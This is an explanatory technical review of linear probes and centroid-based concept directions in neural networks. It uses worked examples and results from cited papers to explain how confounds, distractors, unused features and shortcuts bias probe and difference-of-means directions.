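# Do Centroid-Based Concept Directions Avoid the Spurious Features That Probes Learn?

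## What are concept directions, probes and centroids, and what counts as spurious?

A concept direction is a vector that stands for one human-understandable property, such as "striped" or "true statement", inside a neural network. Researchers compute these vectors to find out what a network has learned from its training data and how it uses what it learned. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers. Probes are known to sometimes rely on features that merely accompany the property, such as the pasture in photographs of horses. Several groups have proposed directions built from centroids as a remedy. These proposals use "centroid" in two senses and "spurious" in three, and the evidence makes little sense unless the reader distinguishes them.

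The quality of a direction matters because people use directions to explain, steer, monitor and train models. To explain a standard image classifier, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, moved its activations along a "dog" direction. The scores for dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, which suggests that the classifier uses the concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, steered LLaMA-2 language models by adding a truth direction to their internal state, which made the models treat false statements as true. Developers can also monitor a model by raising an alarm when its internal state points too far along a direction for, say, harmful content. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also use directions during training, for instance to stop a bird classifier from judging by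 the background. If a "harmful" direction were partly a direction for "rude", the monitor would flag rudeness and the training would suppress it.

### Activations and directions

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, called the layer's activation for that input. An activation has 384 numbers in the version of the image model DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied, and 2,304 in the language model in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point, so a thousand pictures become a cloud of a thousand points.

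The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits it into two claims. The first is that the network embeds features linearly, which means roughly that adding stripes to a picture shifts its activation by a fixed vector. The second is that a linear readout can recover them, meaning that some weighted sum of the activation's numbers is high for striped pictures and low for plain ones. The vector that the network adds may differ from the weights that best detect it. Some concepts have curved or many-dimensional representations, which a single direction captures only partly.

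### Trained probes

To fit a probe for "striped", a researcher runs labelled pictures through the network, perhaps 50 with stripes and 50 without, and stores each activation $z_i$ with its label $y_i$, which is 1 for striped and 0 for plain. Logistic regression, one of the most common methods, then looks for a list of weights $v$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big],\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot z_i+b)}}.$$

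The product $v\cdot z_i$ multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The fraction on the right converts that sum into a probability $p_i$ that the picture is striped. The total is small when the probe gives high probabilities to striped pictures and low ones to plain pictures, and confident mistakes increase it the most. An optimiser adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total.

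The researcher then interprets $v$ as the concept direction, since the probe's score rises fastest along it. In image work, such a vector is called a concept activation vector, or CAV. The formula doesn't guarantee this interpretation, because it measures how well the probe sorts examples, not whether $v$ matches how the network represents stripes. Sorting the training pictures correctly doesn't narrow the choice of direction much either. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted probes for 148 concepts, from "building" to "dog", and every probe sorted its training examples perfectly. Their activations had far more numbers than there were examples, so many different directions could have sorted the examples equally well.

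### Two kinds of centroid

The simplest alternative involves no optimiser. The researcher averages the activations of all striped pictures, averages those of all plain pictures, and subtracts:

$$d=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-},$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the two averages. Each average is a class centroid, and $d$ is the class-mean difference. Suppose, with activations of only two numbers, that the striped pictures give (3, 1) and (5, 3) and the plain ones (1, 1) and (1, 3). The centroids are (4, 2) and (1, 2), and the class-mean difference is (3, 0).

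The same vector has several names. Marks and Tegmark call it the mass-mean direction, and others call it the "difference in means". Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call it a pattern CAV, after a distinction from brain imaging that Fel and colleagues also adopt. In these terms, a trained probe's weights are a filter, suited to detecting the concept, and the class-mean difference is a pattern, which shows how activations move when the concept changes. The two correspond roughly to the two halves of the linear representation hypothesis. In Pahde and colleagues' tests, the pattern was closer to how an image's activation shifted when they inserted the concept, but the filter classified the images better, and they suggest using the filter when only detection matters.

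Concept directions are now commonly computed as class-mean differences. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* computes all its directions this way, using 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept. Its stated reason is that these directions have a stronger causal link to the model's outputs than logistic-regression directions.

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "centroid" in a different sense. Their local-expert centroid is computed for a single input, not averaged over a class. For each number entering a part of the network, they add up that number's effects on all the part's outputs (the row-sum of the Jacobian, the table of those effects). The result summarises what the network does next with one activation, rather than where a group of activations lies, as a class centroid does.

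A single experiment can combine local-expert centroids with a difference of class means, which adds to the confusion between them. Walker and colleagues computed a local-expert centroid for each sentence in a set, averaged these centroids by class, and subtracted one average from the other.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

For example, a researcher might want the direction for "striped" in a classifier that sorts pictures of clothing into shirts, trousers, boots and so on. In this network, colour alone is enough to show how the meanings of "spurious" differ.

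Suppose the researcher's striped pictures happen to show mostly red garments and the plain ones mostly blue. Colour is a confound here because it correlates with the concept in the probe's training data but is not the concept. A probe can do well by detecting colour and ignoring stripes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use "spurious" in this sense, for a feature that helps predict a concept without being causally necessary for it. Probes for truth in language models have the same problem with plausibility, because in many simple datasets the true sentences are also more likely. The problem comes from the choice of examples, so a better set of pictures would remove it without any change to the network.

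A distractor, unlike a confound, is a feature that varies independently of the concept. If half the striped garments and half the plain ones were red, colour would be a distractor. The distinction matters for class centroids because Pahde and colleagues' theoretical case for them concerns distractors, and a method can ignore distractors well while still absorbing every confound.

Suppose next that the network learned its task from garments in random colours. Colour doesn't help tell a shirt from a boot, but the activations may still carry it, and a probe for "red" may detect it. If recolouring a garment doesn't change the network's answer, colour is an unused feature. Walker and colleagues call a feature "spurious" when the network extracts it but it never influences the output. They note that this can happen easily. For example, two groups of pictures may lie far apart at one layer, and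 a later layer whose weights are all zero will merge them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a more ordinary case, in which the unused information is left over from earlier processing. It can also be desirable for a feature to go unused. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, as long as its score does not depend on it.

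Now suppose that every boot in the network's training pictures was red and no other garment was. The network can learn to answer "boot" for anything red, and it will then fail on a blue boot. Colour has become a shortcut, a feature that the network relies on because it predicted the label in training, even though the task is not about colour. Real data contain many shortcuts. In the photographs of skin lesions that Pahde and colleagues work with, for example, band-aids, rulers and ink marks can serve as cues for the diagnosis. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) use "spurious correlations" to refer to correlations with background and texture. The probe makes the final prediction in their set-up, so a confound in the probe's data is also a shortcut in the finished classifier. The two are distinct when a probe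 only inspects a network that somebody else has trained.

The same colour feature can be spurious in one sense and not in another, because whether it is a confound depends on the researcher's examples and whether it is used depends on the network. In the network with the red boots, colour is a shortcut, so it cannot be an unused feature. It is not a confound either if the researcher studying stripes balances the colours of the probe's pictures. In the network trained on random colours, colour is an unused feature and not a shortcut, but it is also a confound if the researcher's striped garments are red.

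Papers disagree about what counts as spurious. Walker and colleagues trained networks on coloured clothing pictures, and they count colour as spurious when it is random but not when it is fully correlated with garment type. Researchers who study shortcuts would call the second case spurious. A method that filters out features the network doesn't use should keep a shortcut, because the network does use it. Someone looking for faults in the network would want that, but someone who wants a direction for "boot" with no redness in it would not.

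The three problems also call for different tests. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes three strengths of the claim that a network "represents" something. Weak decodability means that a probe works on fresh data of the kind it was trained on. In the clothing example, a probe that reads colour passes this test because the fresh striped garments are red too. Strong decodability means that the same probe still works after a deliberate change to the input. The colour-reading probe fails this test if the stripes are removed and the colour is left alone. Steerability means that the network uses the signal for its decisions, so an unused feature fails this test even if its probe passes the other two. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports this gap between decoding and steering in probes fitted by ordinary least squares, which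 decoded their target although interventions along their directions did not have the matching effect. A shortcut can pass all three tests because the network both encodes and uses it, so identifying it as a fault requires a judgement about what the task is supposed to be.

### Tested and untested combinations

Experiments have unevenly covered the six combinations of two kinds of centroid and three kinds of spurious feature. For class centroids, confounds are the best-tested case. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of their test pictures with random ones, class-mean differences did slightly worse than trained probes, and both scored close to 0.5, the level of chance. The evidence on unused features is indirect. Marks and Tegmark showed that class-mean directions usually shift a language model's answers more than trained ones do, but they did not plant a feature that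 they knew the model ignored. For shortcuts, researchers have mostly tested whether a class-mean direction for a known shortcut is accurate enough to help remove it, rather than whether the direction for another concept stays free of the shortcut.

The direct evidence on local-expert centroids, for both unused features and shortcuts, comes from the coloured clothing pictures. The evidence on shortcuts assumes that a network uses colour whenever colour predicts the label. Walker and colleagues' test on language models comes closest to testing a confound, but its training texts were labelled as likely or unlikely, not as true or false, so there was no separate concept for likelihood to confound.

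| | Confound in the probe's data | Unused feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class centroid** | Tested: accuracy of 0.535 on random backgrounds, against 0.551 for trained probes (Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues) | Indirect evidence from interventions (Marks and Tegmark) | Tested as a means of removing a known shortcut (Pahde and colleagues; Fel and colleagues) |
| **Local-expert centroid** | No direct test | Tested: random colours, which became hard to read (Walker and colleagues) | Tested, if the network did rely on colour: colours tied to garment type, which stayed readable (Walker and colleagues) |

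## Why do trained probes rely on features other than their concept?

Probes put weight on features other than their concept for at least three reasons. Some of the weight cancels a distractor, which makes the probe more accurate. Some comes from tiny covariances in directions where the activations hardly vary. Some uses a confound to predict the concept, which can happen even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly.

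### Cancelling a distractor

Marks and Tegmark describe a case with no confound. A language model represents truth along one direction and a distractor feature, which varies independently of truth, along another direction that is not at right angles to the first. They note that such overlaps may be typical. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features in a layer than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles.

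Suppose that activations have two numbers, that truth lies along (1, 0), and that the distractor lies 60 degrees away, along (0.5, 0.87). A true statement adds (1, 0) to the activation and a false one subtracts it. The distractor adds or subtracts four times its own vector, regardless of truth. That gives four equally common activations:

| Statement | Distractor | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.87, −0.5) |
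|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +4 | (3, 3.46) | 3 | 0.87 |
| True | −4 | (−1, −3.46) | −1 | 0.87 |
| False | +4 | (1, 3.46) | 1 | −0.87 |
| False | −4 | (−3, −3.46) | −3 | −0.87 |

With a threshold at zero, a probe along the truth direction gets half the statements wrong, because the distractor affects the score more than truth does. The direction (0.87, −0.5) classifies all four correctly because it is perpendicular to the distractor, so the distractor cannot affect the score. It is also the max-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and logistic regression converges to it when a straight line can separate them. But it lies 30 degrees from the truth direction. The class centroids are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the class-mean difference is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction.

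A weaker distractor tilts the probe less. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, logistic regression finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the class-mean direction. If the activations in the example also contain noise of equal variance in every direction, then a distractor with the same variance as the noise tilts the probe by 14 degrees, and one with nine times that variance tilts it by 27 degrees. A distractor at right angles to truth causes no tilt at any strength.

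The tilt becomes a problem when someone uses the direction for an intervention. The vector (0.87, −0.5) equals 1.15 times the truth vector minus 0.58 times the distractor vector, so adding it to an activation increases the truth feature and also decreases the distractor feature by half as much. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the plain class-mean difference for interventions and for classifying statements of a different kind from the training data. To classify new statements of the same kind, they multiply the difference by $\Sigma^{-1}$, which restores the helpful tilt.

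### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers had met this problem a decade earlier, when they trained classifiers on recordings from many electrodes and assumed that electrodes with large weights were near the relevant brain process. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In their simplest example, one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second electrode records none of the brain signal.

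The useless channel can even get more weight than the useful one. In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and channel 2 alone has 0.04. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

The classifier's weights are a filter, which has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else at once, and nobody can tell from a single weight which of the two it is for. Haufe and colleagues proved that a filter $w$ has exactly one matching pattern $a$, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single signal it is

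$$a\;\propto\;\Sigma_x w=\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,w\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the activation and $\Sigma_x$ its covariance matrix over the whole dataset. In words, the pattern is the covariance of each channel with the classifier's score. In the 60-degree example, the tilted probe scores 0.87 on every true statement and −0.87 on every false one. The covariance of that score with the two activation numbers is (0.87, 0), so the formula turns the tilted direction back into the truth direction.

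For a probe fit to the labels by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between activations and labels. With yes/no labels, that covariance is $p(1-p)(\mu^+-\mu^-)$, where $p$ is the share of positive examples. The pattern is therefore the class-mean difference up to a scale factor, and a researcher can compute it without training a probe.

Haufe and colleagues tested the two kinds of vector on simulated recordings from 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. Over 100 datasets, the weights of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and those of two regularised versions reached 0.65 and 0.76. Patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99, as did the plain covariance with the label. All three classifiers' weights were consistently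 large in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. The simulation favours patterns in one respect, because its distractor was independent of the signal. Haufe and colleagues write that when two processes are correlated, a pattern for one will usually also highlight channels that belong to the other.

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, a paper on vision networks, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) call filters "decoding directions" and patterns "encoding directions". They criticize many studies for using decoding directions in tasks that need the encoding direction, such as measuring a concept's influence on a prediction.

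### Small covariances in quiet directions

In the 60-degree example, activations varied a lot along the distractor. Probes can also go wrong along directions where activations vary little. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen) shows how this happens in probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, instead of a yes/no label.

Their probes minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary least squares, and with $\lambda>0$ it is ridge regression. To see where the weight goes, they describe the activations by their principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The total error then splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let $z_j$ be example $j$'s coordinate along one of these directions and $f_j$ its target value,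 both with their averages subtracted. The weight $w$ on that direction minimises

$$\sum_{j}(wz_j-f_j)^2+\lambda w^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\big(\sum_j z_j^2+\lambda\big)=\sum_j z_jf_j$. Dividing both sides by the number of examples $n$ turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,f)}{\mathrm{var}(z)+\lambda/n}.$$

Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so a small covariance can produce a large weight if the variance is even smaller. In a sample of $n$ points, even a direction unrelated to the target has some covariance with it, typically of size $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the coordinate along that direction and of the target. The resulting weight is about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ approaches zero.

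For example, suppose a probe is trained on 10,000 examples to predict a target with variance 1. One direction encodes the target and has variance 4 and covariance 1 with it, so its weight is 1/4 = 0.25. Another direction is irrelevant, with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.0001, so its weight is 0.0001/0.0001 = 1. The probe's vector points mostly along the irrelevant direction, even though that direction accounts for only 0.01% of the target's variance and the first accounts for 25%. A penalty of $\lambda=100$ adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to each denominator, which lowers the irrelevant direction's weight to about 0.01 and hardly changes the other weight.

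Emneby and colleagues then tested whether interventions along such probes fail in real networks. One of their testbeds is a small transformer trained to predict the next symbol emitted by a hidden Markov model, a random process that here moves between three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, and the probe has to read these three probabilities from the activations. Because the process is known, the researchers could calculate the correct output for any set of probabilities. They pushed the activation towards a chosen set along the probe's directions and measured how far the transformer's output was from the correct one.

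The other testbed is Llama-2-7B, a language model, with 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. The probe estimates the birth year from the activation at the end of the person's name. For the intervention, the researchers replaced one person's coordinate along the probe direction with a second person's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move to the second person's.

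The reference method is Distributed Alignment Search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that these interventions have the intended effect, without optimizing for decoding. Both losses in the table are mean squared errors, and each ridge probe uses the penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to reference |
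|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge ($\lambda=0.1$) | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| | Intervention-trained | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge ($\lambda=10{,}000$) | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| | Intervention-trained | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

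In both networks, the least-squares probe decodes the concept most accurately but is the least effective for steering. On Llama, intervening with it leaves an error of about 3.7 decades, the same as not intervening. The ridge probe reduces that error to 2.7 decades and the intervention-trained direction to 2.5, so even the best direction gives only partial control. The ridge probes are also much closer to the intervention-trained directions than the least-squares probes are, although intervention data was used only to choose their penalty from about a dozen options.

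Sampling noise explains the Llama result well. The covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero along 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components. The least-squares probe also did much worse on fresh data, with a loss of 0.38 against 0.05 on its training examples, so an ordinary held-out test would have given reason to doubt the probe. The small transformer's result is harder to explain, because its dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols and so had no sampling noise. Even so, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. When the researchers fitted the probe to only part of the sequences, it predicted the rest about ten times better than the ridge probe did, yet interventions along the probe's direction still had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues do not establish where the covariance in these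 low-variance directions comes from.

As $\lambda$ grows, the probe loss rises steadily, while the intervention loss falls to a minimum and then rises again. On Llama, the penalty that minimizes the intervention loss also minimizes the angle between the probe's direction and the intervention-trained one. On the small transformer, the angle does not grow again beyond the best penalty, so the intervention loss probably rises for another reason. Heavier penalties shrink the probe's weights, and the steering method compensates for small weights with larger pushes, which may overshoot.

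When $\lambda/n$ is far larger than every variance, the denominators in the weight formula are nearly equal, so the probe points along the covariance with the target. For a yes/no concept, this is the direction of the difference between the class centroids. Ridge regression therefore moves from the filter towards the pattern as the penalty grows, and on Llama the best direction lay between the two.

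Probes may rely on other features because chance covariances are largest in high-variance directions. The highest-variance direction in the Llama data has a variance of 25,570, so with 8,000 prompts its chance covariance with birth year is typically about 1.8. The best ridge probe has a variance of only 3.83, and a direction with that variance cannot have a covariance above 1.96 even if it encodes birth year perfectly. A plain covariance direction, or a class-mean difference computed from too few examples, could therefore pick up a lot of noise from the highest-variance component.

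The advice to use ridge regression is compatible with Haufe and colleagues' conclusion that regularisation does not make a classifier's weights interpretable, because the two concern different problems. A moderate penalty removes weight from low-variance directions but barely affects the correction for a high-variance distractor. In the 60-degree example, a penalty of $\lambda/n=1$ would remove nearly all the weight from a direction with a variance of 0.0001, but it only reduces the probe's tilt from 30 degrees to 28. Reducing the tilt to 16 degrees takes a penalty of 12.

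The theory in *Pretty Linear Liars* covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes in practice are logistic. It proves only that least-squares probes are prone to this failure. The evidence that ridge probes find the directions a network uses comes from the two testbeds. The experiments include only one large language model.

### Confounds among the hardest examples

A probe will obviously use a confound if that makes it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved something stronger, namely that a probe can use a confound when there is no accuracy to gain. They set up conditions that should make a clean probe easy to learn:

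- The network is frozen, and its activations keep the concept and the confound in separate coordinates.
- The concept's coordinates alone can sort every training example correctly.
- The activations are centred on zero, and training finds the max-margin probe.

Under these conditions, the probe still gives the confound some weight if the confound predicts the label on the margin points. These are the examples closest to the boundary of the best clean probe, which uses only the concept's coordinates. The confound doesn't need to predict the label on the other examples.

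Four pictures of shirts can illustrate this. One coordinate measures stripes (positive for striped) and the other measures colour (1 for red, −1 for blue). A faintly striped red shirt has the activation (1, 1) and a boldly striped blue one has (3, −1). A blue shirt that is only just recognisable as plain has (−1, −1), and a clearly plain red one has (−3, 1). The stripe coordinate is enough to separate the two classes, and each class has one red and one blue shirt. A probe that uses only stripes has a margin of 1, set by the faintly striped red shirt and the barely plain blue one. Colour predicts the label for those two shirts, so a probe can increase its margin by using colour too. Giving colour and stripes equal weight puts every shirt 1.41 from the boundary, which is the largest margin any direction can achieve. The max-margin probe therefore relies on colour as much as on stripes. The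 class centroids are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their difference points purely along stripes.

The general proof tilts the clean probe slightly towards the confound while keeping the length of its weight vector fixed. For a small tilt $\varphi$, the concept's contribution to the score shrinks by a factor of $\cos\varphi$, a loss proportional to $\varphi^2$. The confound's contribution grows with $\sin\varphi$, a gain proportional to $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is small enough, the gain is larger than the loss, so every margin point moves away from the boundary. The other examples start farther from the boundary than the margin points, so a small enough tilt leaves them outside the old margin. There is therefore always a tilted probe with a wider margin, so the clean probe cannot be the max-margin one.

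For a concept with a single coordinate, Kumar and colleagues also proved the converse, that the probe uses the confound only if the confound predicts the label on the margin points. This suggests balancing the confound among the hardest examples, those on the margin. Adding a faintly striped blue shirt at (1, −1) and a barely plain red shirt at (−1, 1) to the four pictures makes the purely striped direction optimal again.

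These assumptions often don't hold in practice. Concept and confound rarely occupy separate coordinates in real activations. Logistic regression reaches the max-margin solution only on separable data and after unlimited training, but training of real probes stops earlier and often includes a regularization penalty. So Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these assumptions, on three real text datasets and a synthetic one. In one experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions.

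The experiments tested probes indirectly, through a method that deletes a concept by training a probe for it, removing the probe's direction from all activations, and repeating. The researchers first trained a task classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help it predict the task label. Deleting the concept should then leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. On the contradiction task, however, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the task label were correlated at all. On two datasets of tweets, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race, it fell below 60%.

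These results support the claim less directly than the proof does. Once the method has deleted the concept's direction, later probes can learn only from other features, so some damage is inevitable after many rounds. On the synthetic dataset, accuracy fell to 50% even when concept and task were uncorrelated. But it fell faster when the correlation was stronger, which is better evidence for the claim.

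To measure a single probe's reliance on a confound, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It uses the minority examples, those in which the usual correlation between concept and confound breaks, and compares the probe's accuracy on them with that of a clean probe:

$$\psi=\left|\,1-\frac{\text{accuracy of the probe on minority examples}}{\text{accuracy of a clean probe on minority examples}}\,\right| .$$

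A clean probe is trained on examples that all share the same value of the confound. If the clean probe gets 90% of the minority examples right and the ordinary probe gets 45%, the score is 0.5. On the synthetic dataset, the probes' scores rose close to 1 within the early rounds of deletion.

Later work has mostly accepted the result and tried to work around it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that accurate image probes also often rely heavily on correlated features. Holstege and colleagues extended the analysis of max-margin probes and showed that they favour high-variance features, whereas least-squares probes favour low-variance directions. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites Kumar and colleagues as part of the evidence that deleting a concept also deletes information the task needs, and lists several newer methods that try to avoid this by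 removing a different set of directions. It also describes Mean Projection, which removes the difference between class means without training a probe. The proof about margins does not apply to this method, but the method will still delete part of the confound if the class centroids differ along it.

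## When do class centroids give the right direction, and when must they fail?

Apart from sampling error, the class-mean difference contains exactly the features whose averages differ between the two classes. If the concept is the only such feature, the direction is exact. Otherwise, the direction also includes other features, in amounts we can find with a short calculation.

### The bias formula

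Let $c$ be 1 for a striped garment and −1 for a plain one, and let $s$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose the network represents both features linearly, so that a garment's activation is

$$x = c\,\theta_c+\gamma\,s\,\theta_s+\varepsilon .$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the direction the researcher wants, $\theta_s$ is the colour direction, $\gamma$ is how strongly the network encodes colour compared with stripes, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages to zero for every kind of garment. Half the garments are striped and half are red, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features. Among striped garments $c$ is always 1 and $s$ averages $\rho$, so their centroid is $\theta_c+\rho\gamma\theta_s$. The centroid of the plain garments is the negative of this. The class-mean difference is therefore

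$$d=\mu^+-\mu^-=2\,(\theta_c+\rho\gamma\,\theta_s).$$

When $\rho=0$, the colour term is zero and $d$ points exactly along the concept, however strongly the network encodes colour and whatever the angle between the two directions. This is why the class-mean difference gave the right direction in the 60-degree example, where the distractor was independent of truth. For any other $\rho$, $d$ also contains a colour component proportional to $\rho$ times the strength of the colour encoding. Sample size does not appear in the formula, so collecting more examples of the same kind does not reduce the bias. If several features correlate with the concept, each adds its own term.

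Only the difference in how often red appears in each class matters. If a share $p^+$ of the striped garments and $p^-$ of the plain ones are red, the same derivation gives $p^+-p^-$ in place of $\rho$, so a dataset in which 90% of both classes are red has no colour bias.

If $\theta_c$ and $\theta_s$ are perpendicular and of length 1, the tangent of the angle between $d$ and the concept is $\rho\gamma$:

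| Correlation $\rho$ | Angle from concept, $\gamma=1$ | Angle from concept, $\gamma=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.1 | 6° | 27° |
| 0.5 | 27° | 68° |
| 0.8 | 39° | 76° |
| 1 | 45° | 79° |

A correlation of 0.1 with a strong spurious feature can distort a centroid direction as much as a correlation of 0.5 with a weak one. Researchers usually know roughly how much the concept and the spurious feature correlate in their data, but they rarely know the feature's strength, $\gamma$, so a small correlation is not enough to show that the direction is free of the spurious feature.

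The sign of the correlation matters too, because biases of opposite sign offset each other when two datasets are pooled. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the statement. In the negated versions ("is not in"), the correlation is −0.63. If log probability varies equally in both sets and the model encodes it in the same way, pooling them in equal numbers reduces the correlation to 0.11.

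Planting a confound in the data used to compute a language model's steering vectors had the effect the formula predicts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, grouped prompts for ten concepts into five topics and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed a steering vector from each dataset by subtracting the average of all the classes' centroids from the concept's centroid. The vector from the skewed data had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept expression, fluency and instruction-following, it scored 0.306, against 0.565 for the vector from the natural mix. Removing the topic direction from the skewed vector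 raised its score to 0.583, so the topic component accounts for the whole loss. The researchers did not measure $\gamma$, so the result confirms the direction of the effect but not its size.

Random labelling errors are less harmful than confounds. If a researcher mislabels a random share $\eta$ of each class, the centroids move towards each other and their difference $d$ becomes $(1-2\eta)d$, which is shorter but points the same way. Replacing some examples with examples of one other behaviour adds that behaviour's direction and turns the vector. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that in language models, coordinated corruption of this kind systematically turned the difference of means away from the true steering vector, while random corruption and mislabelling did not. Robust estimation of the means only partly corrected the turn.

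### A confound that turns the direction by 76 degrees

Holstege and colleagues simulate the same model of activations with settings under which a class-mean difference can go badly wrong. The two directions are perpendicular, colour is five times as strong as stripes ($\gamma=5$), and the features agree in 90% of garments, so $\rho=0.8$. Each underlying feature has noise of variance 0.01, which becomes 0.25 along the colour direction because $\gamma$ multiplies the noise too.

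The centroid of the striped garments is 0.9 × (1, 5) + 0.1 × (1, −5) = (1, 4), and that of the plain ones is (−1, −4). Their difference points along (1, 4), 76 degrees from the concept and only 14 degrees from the confound. A least-squares probe instead has the weights

$$w=\Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,c)=\begin{pmatrix}1.01&4\\4&25.25\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\4\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.973\\0.004\end{pmatrix},$$

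which lie a quarter of a degree from the concept.

| Garment | Share | Average activation | Score along (1, 4) | Score along (0.973, 0.004) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, red | 45% | (1, 5) | 21 | 0.99 |
| Striped, blue | 5% | (1, −5) | −19 | 0.95 |
| Plain, red | 5% | (−1, 5) | 19 | −0.95 |
| Plain, blue | 45% | (−1, −5) | −21 | −0.99 |

With a threshold at zero, the class-mean difference misclassifies almost all striped blue and plain red garments. They lie on the wrong side of the threshold by more than nine standard deviations of the noise, which has a standard deviation of 2 along this direction. The direction still classifies 90% of the training data correctly, because the features agree in 90% of it. On a counterbalanced test set, its accuracy is 50%. The least-squares probe classifies essentially every garment correctly in both the training data and the test set.

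A probe trained to minimise squared error uses the variation within each class, which averaging discards. Among the striped garments, the colour coordinate jumps between 5 and −5 and has a variance of 9.25, while the stripe coordinate stays close to 1 and has a variance of 0.01. Any weight on colour therefore scatters the scores of garments with the same label, which raises the squared error. The centroids would be the same in a dataset where the network really did represent stripes along (1, 4), with every striped garment's activation near (1, 4) and every plain one's near (−1, −4). A method that uses only the two centroids must return the same direction for both datasets, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

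The least-squares probe can distinguish the two features only because they disagree in 10% of garments. If they always agreed, the probe's weights would be (0.50, 0.10), a striped blue garment would score exactly zero, and the data would not show whether the labels refer to stripes or to colour.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset close to this limit. The dataset contrasts a model's successes and failures at recognising that one sentence contradicts another. When the model succeeds, it almost always outputs "contradiction", and when it fails, it outputs "entailment", so the class-mean difference should mostly capture a preference for one label. Using the first principal component instead did not help, and steering with it reduced accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

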